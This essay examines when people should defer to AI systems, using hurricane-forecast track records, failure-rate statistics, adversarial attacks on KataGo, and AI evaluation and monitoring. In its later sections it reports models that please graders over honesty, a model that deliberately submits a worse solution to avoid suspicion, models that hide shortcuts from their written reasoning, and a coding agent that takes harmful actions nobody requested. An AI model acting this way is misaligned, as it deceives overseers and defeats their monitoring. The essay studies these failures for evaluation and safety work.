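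Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann reply in defense of preemption that an authority's verdict takes away the force of a layperson's reasons. They call this source-sensitive defeat, which Lange describes as concerning the credibility of the source of one's evidence. A negative biopsy would count directly against cancer, and a blurred image would weaken any conclusion drawn from it. Learning that a much better reader disagrees instead shows the doctor that she, the source of her own opinion, is the less reliable reader. On this account she is not throwing away good evidence, because her reading is no longer good evidence once she has a better one.

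This reply also weakens Lackey's objection. The doctor's reasons for thinking the nodule benign lose their force, but evidence of a software fault does not, since it concerns the system and not the nodule. The peanut also still counts as a reason if the system never had that information, because the verdict can hardly replace a reason that played no part in it.

The reply works less well when the evidence against a source comes from the content of its claims. Elga's only reason to doubt the forecaster who predicts eggplants is his own view of what can fall from the sky. If he had to set that view aside whenever an authority gave a verdict, he could never use it to discover that the forecaster had gone mad. Preemption therefore needs an exception for verdicts that are absurd enough, and a person needs some competence to recognize them. When the authority is far more competent than she is,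 she will find it hard to tell an absurd verdict from a brilliant one.

Weighing several opinions also gives some protection against a bad source. In one test in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, one member of each AI team received the worst possible answer to a survival exercise and instructions to make the team do worse. The teams' performance hardly fell. The paper's explanation is that the majority filtered out the bad input. But a majority can also outvote the one member who is right, which makes it harder to benefit from a real expert.

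### Lange's rule for AI systems

Lange applies the dispute to AI. He uses "AI preemptionism" for the view that the output of a recognized artificial authority should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. He thinks this view is especially tempting because AI systems can be very accurate, don't get tired, and can improve faster than people. He adds that they are free of social and economic pressures, which may reduce conflicts of interest. That is doubtful as long as companies with commercial interests train and sell the systems.

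Lange rejects AI preemptionism because he thinks the usual objections are even stronger for machines. A system's success may lead users to assume that it already accounts for whatever they know. The system may also shape what they read and see, so they rarely come across evidence against it. And human experts reveal some of their mistakes by hesitating or contradicting themselves, while AI systems, in his view, show no hesitation, self-doubt or accessible reasoning. This description fits a program that outputs only a number. It fits language models less well, because they can express doubt and give reasons, though these need not reflect how the model reached its answer.

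Lange's own proposal is a total evidence view with a practical rule. Users should defer by default to a system that qualifies as an authority, but should withhold or reconsider their deference under any of four conditions:

- The claim lies outside the system's validated domain.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
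- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He defines the total evidence view as adding the system's output to the user's own reasons, but the rule is closer to preemption. Under the rule, when none of the four conditions applies, the doctor must defer even if she still thinks the smooth edge points to a benign nodule, so the edge makes no difference. A preemptionist who accepted exceptions for faulty systems and new information could follow nearly the same rule, so in practice the dispute is mostly about how easily a user may invoke them.

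### Applying the rule to the scan

The doctor can sometimes tell that a case is outside the system's domain without being able to read the scan. If the manufacturer tested the system only on adults and her patient is nine, she has a good reason to hesitate. The condition is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which may come without a list of the tasks it was tested on. Even a clear list may not help if the patient has a rare disease that looks like a common one, because the doctor would need the right diagnosis to know that the case was outside the system's domain.

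She can't easily notice recurring errors on her own. When the system reports a high probability of cancer, a biopsy usually shows whether the patient has it. When the system reports a low probability, she may send the patient home and never learn that he had cancer. She also sees only a small share of the system's cases. A hospital that follows up every patient for several years is much better placed to apply this condition.

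The condition about conflicting authorities becomes much less useful as the competence gap widens. Lange cites work that recommends a second human opinion when a doctor and an AI system disagree. That is sensible as long as other doctors are about as reliable as the system. If the system surpasses all of them, only another AI system can be comparably reliable, and it may share the same flaws. The condition also doesn't settle what to believe. If one trusted system gives a probability of 90% and another gives 30%, the doctor can't adopt both, and Roussos argues that models of deference can't resolve such conflicts satisfactorily.

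The doctor might also be the conflicting authority herself. If she is about as reliable as the system, Elga says she should give its opinion the same weight as her own. He argues that favoring her own opinion would have an absurd result. Each time they disagreed, she would conclude that the system had probably made the mistake. After enough disagreements, she would believe that she was the better reader, even though no one had checked any of the diagnoses.

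Critics of the equal weight view say it makes people spineless, because they would have to suspend judgment on every question that divides people they respect. They also object that if 99 equally able people had considered the same question, a person's own careful thought would count for only one vote in a hundred. These objections matter less for a doctor deciding how much to defer to one very capable AI system. If she is clearly less reliable than the system, she can give its opinion more than half the weight and still keep her convictions about everything else. But she needs some estimate of how reliable each of them is, and her impression of who was right in their past disagreements is a poor guide unless she knows how the patients turned out.

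New evidence is the easiest condition for her to apply. If she knows what information the system received, she can see that the peanut was not part of it, even if she doesn't understand how the system reads images. Giving the system the missing fact and asking for a new estimate is usually better than guessing how much the fact should change the old one. But the more of a patient's records the system has, the less often she will have information that it lacks.

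This condition is also easy to invoke too often. It requires only a reason that the system plausibly did not consider, and a doctor who can't see how the system works can say that of almost any reason. The more she knows about lungs, the more such reasons she will think of. If the system's figure already reflects most of them, her expertise will lead her to override it more often and make her less accurate. She would do better to invoke the condition only for facts that she knows were missing from the system's input.

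A patient using the system at home is less able than the doctor to apply the conditions. He may know his own history better than anyone, but he probably can't tell which parts of it matter, what the system has been validated for, or whether another source is equally reliable. Lange accepts that his account is demanding. He thinks specialized medical imaging systems come closest to meeting its requirements, if they have undergone rigorous clinical validation and doctors have a way to question unusual results. In such cases, the individual user relies largely on the hospital, the manufacturer and the regulator to apply the conditions.

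Lange thinks his rule would help doctors keep their skills, because they would have to stay alert to reasons not to defer. But a doctor can notice that a patient is too young for the system, or that the system never received a test result, without practicing how to read a scan. To keep that skill, she would probably have to read some scans before seeing the system's answer, even when this added nothing to the diagnosis.

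He also argues that the rule gives an epistemic reason for human control, separate from moral reasons such as accountability, because someone has to notice when a system is wrong or outside its domain. This reason holds only as long as people are good at noticing these problems. Software can check whether a patient's age is within the system's validated range, perhaps more reliably than a busy doctor can. If software came to apply all four conditions better than people could, the epistemic argument would favor leaving the checks to software, and the case for human control would rest on the moral reasons alone.

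The doctor often doesn't need to settle whose probability is right. If a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer is above 10%, it is worthwhile at both her original estimate of 20% and the system's 90%, and it will probably show whether the nodule is cancer. The disagreement matters more when her estimate is 20% and the system's is 1%. If she defers, the patient goes home without a biopsy, and she and the hospital may not find out for years whether the system was right.

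## What a track record can show

A person who can't judge an AI system's answers needs some other reason to think the system is reliable. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five signs that can help. Two are direct evidence of competence: an expert's past results, and assessments by other experts, including credentials such as degrees. The other three are the arguments the two experts give, how many other experts agree with each, and whether either has a stake in the answer.

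Hardwig described a layman's trust in an expert as blind. Goldman replies that a layman who lacks the expert's reasons may still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good ones. Goldman thinks past results may be the best source of such reasons, but if the layman can't judge the expert's answers, it is hard to see how he could have judged the earlier ones.

Goldman's solution is that a layman may be unable to answer a question at one time but easily able to answer it at another. Few people in 2001 could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. On that day, anyone there will be able to check by looking up. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a layman can infer that she has a way of knowing that he lacks, even if he has no idea what it is. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as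 when a doctor picks the right drug from tens of thousands.

Credentials are less direct evidence of expertise than a track record. A medical degree means that other doctors thought the holder had mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental, so it is only as reliable as their judgment. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals have plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. Laypeople can give credentials a firmer basis by verifying a few experts by their results and then extending some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

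### Two seasons of hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting is close to ideal for building a track record. A forecaster states where the center of a storm will be in five days, and five days later anyone with satellite data can measure the error. Forecasts don't affect the storm's path, so all forecasters can be compared against the same outcome. Advice on business strategy can't be compared this way, because following it changes the outcome.

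The US National Hurricane Center issues official forecasts of each storm's track (path) and intensity (strength). Its specialists work from several computer models. Traditional models solve the equations that govern the atmosphere, while Google DeepMind's AI model learned patterns from past weather. The center began using AI models in its operations in June 2025, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones at nearly every range in the 2025 Atlantic season. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes* quotes the center's own assessment that the margin was slight for forecasts 12 to 72 hours ahead.

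The model did even better in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, through September 6, the model's five-day track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than the center's. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, but both were less accurate than those from HCCA, a blend of models that the center corrects for their recent biases.

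In October, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida. Conventional models first predicted it would head toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Three days ahead, DeepMind's model also predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The main physics-based systems predicted landfall a day or more too late (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*).

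The center's specialists gave the model more weight as its record grew, and in 2026 they added it to some of the blends they consult. But they still departed from it. Two days before Isaias came ashore, they moved their forecast track east, but it was still west of DeepMind's, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). Over both seasons, their track errors would have been smaller on average if they had used the model's forecasts unchanged, so in this respect they resemble the doctor who overrides a better reader of X-rays.

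The forecasters had a reason to depart from the model, however. Its forecasts can jump back and forth from one run to the next, and officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast need a steady forecast, so the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's track had the smaller error overall but swung erratically, while the official track moved gradually east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

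Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, told AFP that specialists are more important than ever, because an algorithm does not look at live aircraft and satellite data to determine a storm's current structure. That is a good reason to let specialists adjust the model's forecast, but the track scores do not show that their adjustments make it more accurate. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the official forecast surpasses any individual model, but the track figures from both seasons show otherwise.

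The specialists trust the model because of its track record, not because they understand it. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that he is a little uncomfortable because he doesn't know why the model gets the right answer. Goldman's layman doesn't know why the astronomer is right either, and in both cases the track record is good evidence.

### What a clean record rules out

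Every hurricane forecast misses by some measurable distance, so a few dozen storms can show which forecaster is usually closer. Rare, serious failures are much harder to measure. Suppose an AI system completes n tasks without a failure, and that each task independently has the same probability p of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

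(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean tasks, the bound is 0.3%, so a system with that record could still fail about 300 times in its next 100,000 tasks. That figure is an upper limit, and someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would now expect about 100 failures.

Whether 0.3% is low enough depends on how much a failure costs. If an error in a company's payment software would cost $2 million, a failure rate of 0.3% means an average loss of $6,000 per task. To be 95% confident that the average loss is below $50 per task, the company would need 120,000 tasks without a failure. If the system fails once, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the company needs nearly 190,000 tasks in total.

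A track record is also stronger evidence when its cases are independent. The hurricane center updates its forecasts every six hours, so a storm that lasts a week produces 28 of them. A model that misjudges the winds steering the storm may get most of the 28 wrong, so the number of storms is a better measure of how much evidence there is. The Atlantic and eastern Pacific had 30 named storms between them in 2026 (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*). A model that avoided a disastrous miss in all 30 could still have one in about 10% of storms in the long run. Likewise, a thousand nearly identical coding tasks provide much less evidence than a thousand varied ones.

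Strictly, the bound also applies only to the version that produced the record. The meteorologist Michael Lowry told Meszaros that developers update AI weather models within months or even weeks, but traditional models once a year at best. Developers can test a new version on past storms instead of waiting for new ones, as long as the model was not trained on those storms. An AI system that negotiates contracts is harder to retest, because nobody can replay last year's negotiations to see how the other side would have responded.

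### Tasks outside the record

Even a very long record provides no guarantee about tasks unlike those in it. Suppose a share w of a system's new tasks is of a kind it has never faced. In the worst case it fails all of them, so the bound on its overall failure rate becomes:

(1 − w) × 3/n + w

If w is 10% and n is 1,000, the bound is 10.3%. A million more clean tasks of the old kind would reduce it only to about 10%.

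Goldman thinks that someone who keeps answering hard questions correctly probably has knowledge and methods that will work on new ones. This is often right for human experts, but an AI system can be good at one task without being good at a closely related one. In 2025, an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted hurricanes' tracks about as well as DeepMind's did. But Local 10 calls the European model "absolutely atrocious" at predicting the same storms' intensity, because it did worse than a simple forecast from historical averages.

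The European Centre's developers learned of the fault because instruments measure a hurricane's winds. In August 2026 they introduced a correction that cut the model's intensity errors to a third of their former size in tests on the previous season. If nobody had been able to measure wind speed, the model's excellent track record would have been a reason to trust its intensity forecasts too.

Work that nobody can check is in this position permanently. However many checkable tasks a system completes, n stays at zero for the rest.

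The way systems are trained also gives a reason to expect worse results on work that evaluators can't check. Developers can reward correct answers only where someone can check them, and on other tasks they may have to rely on human approval, as in RLHF. A system's success on checkable tasks may therefore come from training it never received on the others.

Evaluators can partly check a system's judgment by testing it on hard-to-judge questions whose answers they already know. For example, they could give it the information available to a government in 1990 and compare its advice with what later happened. But a modern system's training data probably includes accounts of what happened next. The evaluators would also have to decide whether the old question was similar enough to the new one, which can take the expertise they lack.

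### Gaps in superhuman Go programs

A system can be excellent on average at a single, easily checked task and still fail badly when someone looks for its weaknesses. In work published in 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat it.

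The attacking program's best method was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

KataGo had played a vast number of games in training without learning to defend against attacks involving rings of stones, because such rings seldom arise in ordinary play. A test against strong human players would have shown almost no failures, and would have correctly estimated how KataGo would do against similar opponents. The attacker changed the mix of positions so that these rings came up in nearly every game.

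KataGo's developers then trained it on positions from the attacks. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested this repair and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a program built on a different kind of neural network. Newly trained attackers beat the three programs in 91%, 81% and 78% of games. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring, so the repairs had stopped particular attacks without removing the underlying weakness.

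How much this matters depends on who chooses the tasks. No one controls hurricanes to exploit the weaknesses of DeepMind's model, but an AI agent that reads email from strangers or negotiates prices deals with people who would profit from its mistakes and can try thousands of approaches. A better test of such an agent is to pay skilled people to try to make it fail. If they don't succeed, that is evidence only that attackers with similar skill and effort wouldn't either.

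### Results before and after correction

Many AI systems work under human review, so a manager has to decide whether a system's record should count its results before or after correction. Azevedo argues in *Minimal Oversight* (June 2026) that a system should gain autonomy based only on its results before correction. Corrected results also reflect the reviewers' skill and can hide how weak the system is, which Azevedo calls "masking."

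In his main example, a system gets about 667 of 1,000 tasks right, and reviewers catch and fix 70% of its errors, so the company delivers about 900 correct results. A manager who saw only the 90% might conclude that the system no longer needed review. Without the reviewers, accuracy would fall to 67%. Correction can also hide a decline in the system's own accuracy. If reviewers catch and fix 90% of errors and the system's accuracy drops from 90% to 70%, the accuracy of the delivered work drops only from 99% to 97%.

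Azevedo's evidence comes from one reconstructed software project and simulations built on his own assumptions, and he says this is not a test in real use. In the simulations, a policy based on corrected results granted 36% too much authority. That figure depends on his settings, but the argument depends only on the arithmetic. Corrected results are still the right measure for other decisions, such as whether a customer should buy work that reviewers will keep checking.

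He assumes in his model that correction never makes the work worse, but the hurricane center's track forecasts show that it can. The official track includes the specialists' adjustments, and on average it was less accurate than the track from DeepMind's model alone. The difference is visible because meteorologists score the two separately. If they had scored only the official forecast, DeepMind's model would have looked worse than it is, and forecasters might have given it too little weight.

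A separate record of uncorrected work overstates a system's accuracy when reviewers miss errors. The reviewers in Azevedo's example would find only 233 of the system's 333 errors. Their log would show an accuracy of 77% instead of 67%, and the corrected work would look perfect. The company could learn the true figure by giving better-qualified people much more time to examine a random sample. If nobody can find the remaining errors, the record of uncorrected work will still make the system look better than it is.

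### When a system recognizes the test

Tests by developers and outside organizations serve as credentials for AI systems. A learner who stops at red lights during a driving test usually knows how to stop at others, but he may not do so when no examiner is in the car. Similarly, if an AI system can tell a test from real work, its conduct in real work remains uncertain however many tests it passes.

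OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model in November 2026, describes increased signs that the model was aware of being evaluated. OpenAI uses alignment tests to check whether a model behaves as intended, and its card for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had already listed such awareness as a limit on what those tests can show about behavior outside them.

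A system that recognizes a test may still behave as it normally would. But the 3/n bound depends on test tasks being a fair sample of the work to come. If a system recognizes every test, 1,000 clean tests put a limit on its failure rate only during tests. The problem is greater for tests of conduct than for tests of skill, because a system can hide bad intentions but can't fake the ability to solve a hard problem.

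Evaluators can make tests more realistic or collect evidence from real work. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs of misaligned behavior whenever outside customers have it use tools, which takes significant computing power. The resulting record covers the model's conduct in ordinary use, but it includes only the misconduct that the monitors can detect. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

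### When the tests are too easy

A test is saturated when a system passes nearly all of it. The result then shows that the system can do at least that much, but not how much more. METR, an organization that tests advanced AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long people need to do them. Most tasks in its original set took people eight hours or less. By early 2026 even an expanded set was nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*.

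Anthropic had the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. In a risk report that February, it argued that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months.

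METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of 16 employees provided little evidence about the risk. The most skeptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." Even if all 16 had chosen it, they might each have put the probability at 1% or at 45%. Five first gave a different answer. When Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, four changed to the skeptical answer and one never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but noted that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result. The survey's title and wording also suggested which conclusion the company expected.

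METR's earlier trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had also made it skeptical that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. A survey of experienced users, like Goldman's assessments by other experts, is only as reliable as the judgment of the people consulted.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though Anthropic did not remove anything. The months of public use are good evidence on this question, since people would probably notice if a model took over a whole field of research. They would be much weaker evidence that the model's everyday advice was sound, because bad advice can go unnoticed for years.

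## Motives, explanations and second opinions

An evaluator who has to rely on an AI system's advice will want more evidence than a good track record. A patient can ask whether his surgeon gains from the operation, listen to her reasons, and find out whether other surgeons agree. These are the remaining signs on Goldman's list, and evaluators can look for all of them in AI systems too.

### What a professional has to lose

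A surgeon can earn a fee by recommending an operation her patient doesn't need, and the patient will probably never find out. A heavy penalty can make up for this weak checking. Suppose the fee is $2,000, and she would lose her license and $3 million in future earnings if she were caught. Even if the chance of being caught is only 1 in 1,000, her expected loss is $3,000, which is more than the fee. Lawsuits and damage to her reputation add to the penalty, and many surgeons would refuse anyway because they care about their patients.

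An AI system has no license or savings to lose. The company that sells it can lose a lawsuit or customers, so it has a reason to train the system well. But penalties reach the system only through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. Developers can deduct points when a monitor catches the model breaking a rule, which works somewhat like a fine.

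If a monitor misses a violation that helped a model finish its task, the model gets a high score, and training makes such violations more likely. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that a model can learn this way to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around. A surgeon who gets away with an unnecessary operation may also be tempted to do another, but she still knows what she could lose if she were caught.

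### Models that side with the grader

A model that pursues good work and a model that pursues high scores behave the same way as long as the grader rewards good work. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, published an experiment that distinguishes the two (Højmark, Scheurer et al., *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

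The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents, written to look like news articles or textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the researchers had put the claims in the prompt instead, a capable model might have disbelieved them or suspected a test.

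Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, even though it could not finish its task without that tool. For a version from late in training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, and the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty broke it 9% of the time. For a version from early in training, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap was 16 percentage points rather than 78. If the documents had merely drawn attention to honesty, both copies would have changed in the same way.

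The late version also showed a larger gap than the early one in a test that pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator. Even on trivial matters of programming style, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the trend was stronger on some tasks. To validate the method, the researchers applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on its tasks. On one matter of style, that model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

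OpenAI does not release models in this state, and safety training might weaken the tendency or just hide it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn that penalizing bad behavior may teach a model only what its graders reward, without changing its underlying preferences. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on an open model, Olmo 3, but did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce it, at least not to a degree this method can detect.

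*Physics of RL*, an essay based on a mathematical toy model, proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, while a habit such as writing short programs earns points only where the grader rewards short programs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) gives a more general mathematical framework for how training pressures make a trait more or less common. It also predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Developers need varied training to make a system good at many things, so if the prediction is right, the systems that most exceed their evaluators' abilities could also be the most inclined to please them.

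People work for approval too, and a hospital may be content with a surgeon who is careful only because she fears a lawsuit. A patient can sue her years later, so she has a reason to be careful even when nobody can judge her work today. A model that pursues only the score for its current task has no such reason when the grader can't tell good work from bad, because doing the work well won't raise its score.

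That short horizon has one advantage. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers reward-seekers and similar systems easier to defend against than schemers, which secretly pursue long-term goals. Copies of a reward-seeking model generally share no goal they could work toward together, and small concessions would satisfy many of them. The paper still expects enormous risks from such systems if they become vastly more capable than people.

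### What written reasoning reveals

A patient who can't judge the medicine can still learn something about a surgeon from her explanation, because he may notice that she contradicts herself or avoids his questions. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, could be better evidence than the surgeon's explanation, because a model uses it to work out its answer, while the surgeon is explaining a decision she has already made.

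Evaluators have learned a good deal from models' written reasoning. One version of o3 was asked for a random odd number, but its input included a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones. It reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. Without the written reasoning, this answer would have looked like a careless mistake. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case in which an Anthropic model obtained the correct answers to a task without authorization. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

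A model's reasoning doesn't always reveal its motives. In tests designed to detect reward-seeking, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of cases but acted to please it in 39% to 42%, so they sometimes acted to please the grader without mentioning it.

Training can also make a model's reasoning less revealing. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

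Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model's conduct had greatly improved. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

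That policy cannot help if models no longer need to write their reasoning down. Several of the properties that let evaluators monitor AI systems are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute's researchers found that some are weakening faster than they expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

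A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only those that would take about 6. Recent models are also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to, although the tests do not show how often they do this in ordinary use. Innocent-looking reasoning is becoming weaker evidence that a model is behaving well, though reasoning that reveals a plan to cheat is still strong evidence against it.

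### Explanations that persuade

Users see written reasoning too, often as a summary. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that it makes a system look like someone thinking carefully. In their view, this appearance makes deference possible but doesn't cause it by itself, since people don't defer to everyone who can think. They argue that people defer if they also believe the apparent thinker knows more than they do.

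The paper makes a conceptual argument and cites experiments that support parts of it. In one, some clinicians saw an AI explanation that contradicted known medical facts, and several decided that "the model must know something I don't." In another, on diagnosing skin conditions, laypeople who saw explanations relied too much on the AI system, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its wrong advice.

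Lack and colleagues go too far when they recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons. If a system cites a tax rule as its reason for moving an expense to another year, an accountant can look up the rule and test the argument, whether or not the system reached its answer in the way it describes.

The warning is sound for a patient who can't test the argument. He learns only that the system can produce a plausible explanation, which models trained on human approval can also do for wrong answers. Even an accurate account of how the system reached its conclusion might not help him, since he would have to recognize any faulty step. Lack and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can make people more likely to follow wrong recommendations.

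### How much agreement proves

A patient who can't follow two surgeons' reasons may be reassured that both recommend the same operation. He should be less reassured if they tend to make the same mistakes. Goldman gives the extreme case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement is no further evidence that he is right.

Correlated errors have a milder form of this effect. Suppose two AI models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. The table shows what happens if their errors are independent, if each model shares half of its errors with the other, and if they share all of them.

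| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 | 900 |
| One right, one wrong | 180 | 100 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 99% | 94% | 90% |

If the two models' errors are independent, an answer that both give is wrong about 1 time in 82. If they share half their errors, it is wrong 1 time in 18. Sharing errors also makes the second model a worse check on the first, because it then disagrees with only 50 of the first model's 100 errors instead of 90.

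Shared errors also make the models agree more often, on 900 questions instead of 820. An evaluator who can't check the answers might take this as a sign that the models have improved, although each is right exactly as often as before.

Asking more models doesn't solve the problem if they all have the same flaw. Suppose the 50 shared errors come from a mistake in the data that every model learned from. A majority vote would get those 50 questions wrong however many models took part. Unanimity can also become slightly weaker evidence as models are added. Each new model makes a few mistakes of its own, which reduces the number of questions they all get right but not the number they all get wrong. If the models' other errors are independent, ten models would be unanimously right on about 553 questions and unanimously wrong on 50, so a unanimous answer would be right 92% of the time.

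Human experts share errors too. Many doctors, for example, learned from the same textbooks. But two models from one company may share training data, methods and graders, and even competing companies train their models on much of the same text. Evaluators can measure how far models' errors overlap only on questions with known answers. They have to assume the overlap is about the same on questions nobody can check.

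### Anthropic's AI reviewer

In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing human approval with a second AI system as the default check on its coding agent, Claude Code. This reviewer blocks actions it classifies as dangerous and allows the rest. To compare it with people, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the tester saw an approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run.

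The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only 6 that the reviewer missed, and both missed 110. Using both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), so a person would have added very little to the reviewer.

In these figures, people's errors are also somewhat correlated with the reviewer's. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. They caught only 6, so the commands the reviewer missed were probably harder than average for people too.

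The testers seem to have failed mainly through inattention. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. They also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than at work. Claude Code's users do exercise judgment when the question is broader. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions.

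Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. But users chose their kind of approval, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Another model graded the harm.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. An agent that doesn't wait for approval can do more work, and the company reports that business customers who adopted the reviewer produce about 25% more code submissions. But it also asked outsiders to test the reviewer, which missed 12% of Apollo Research's simulated attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, so the 7% figure doesn't estimate how much the reviewer misses in ordinary use.

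An earlier account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a less favorable figure. The reviewer missed 17% of the 52 real cases the company had collected in which the agent tried to do more than an employee wanted. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. The company concedes that the reviewer is arguably a step backward for anyone who already checks every action carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

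With this change, users rely less on the agent and more on the reviewer, which was also a Claude model in the version described there. Anthropic shows the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. Withholding the explanations and the results of earlier actions also improved the reviewer's accuracy in tests.

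This protects the reviewer from persuasion but not from mistakes it shares with the agent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some changes has not given it permission to overwrite the project's history. The agent had presumably misread the request in the same way, or it would not have attempted the action.

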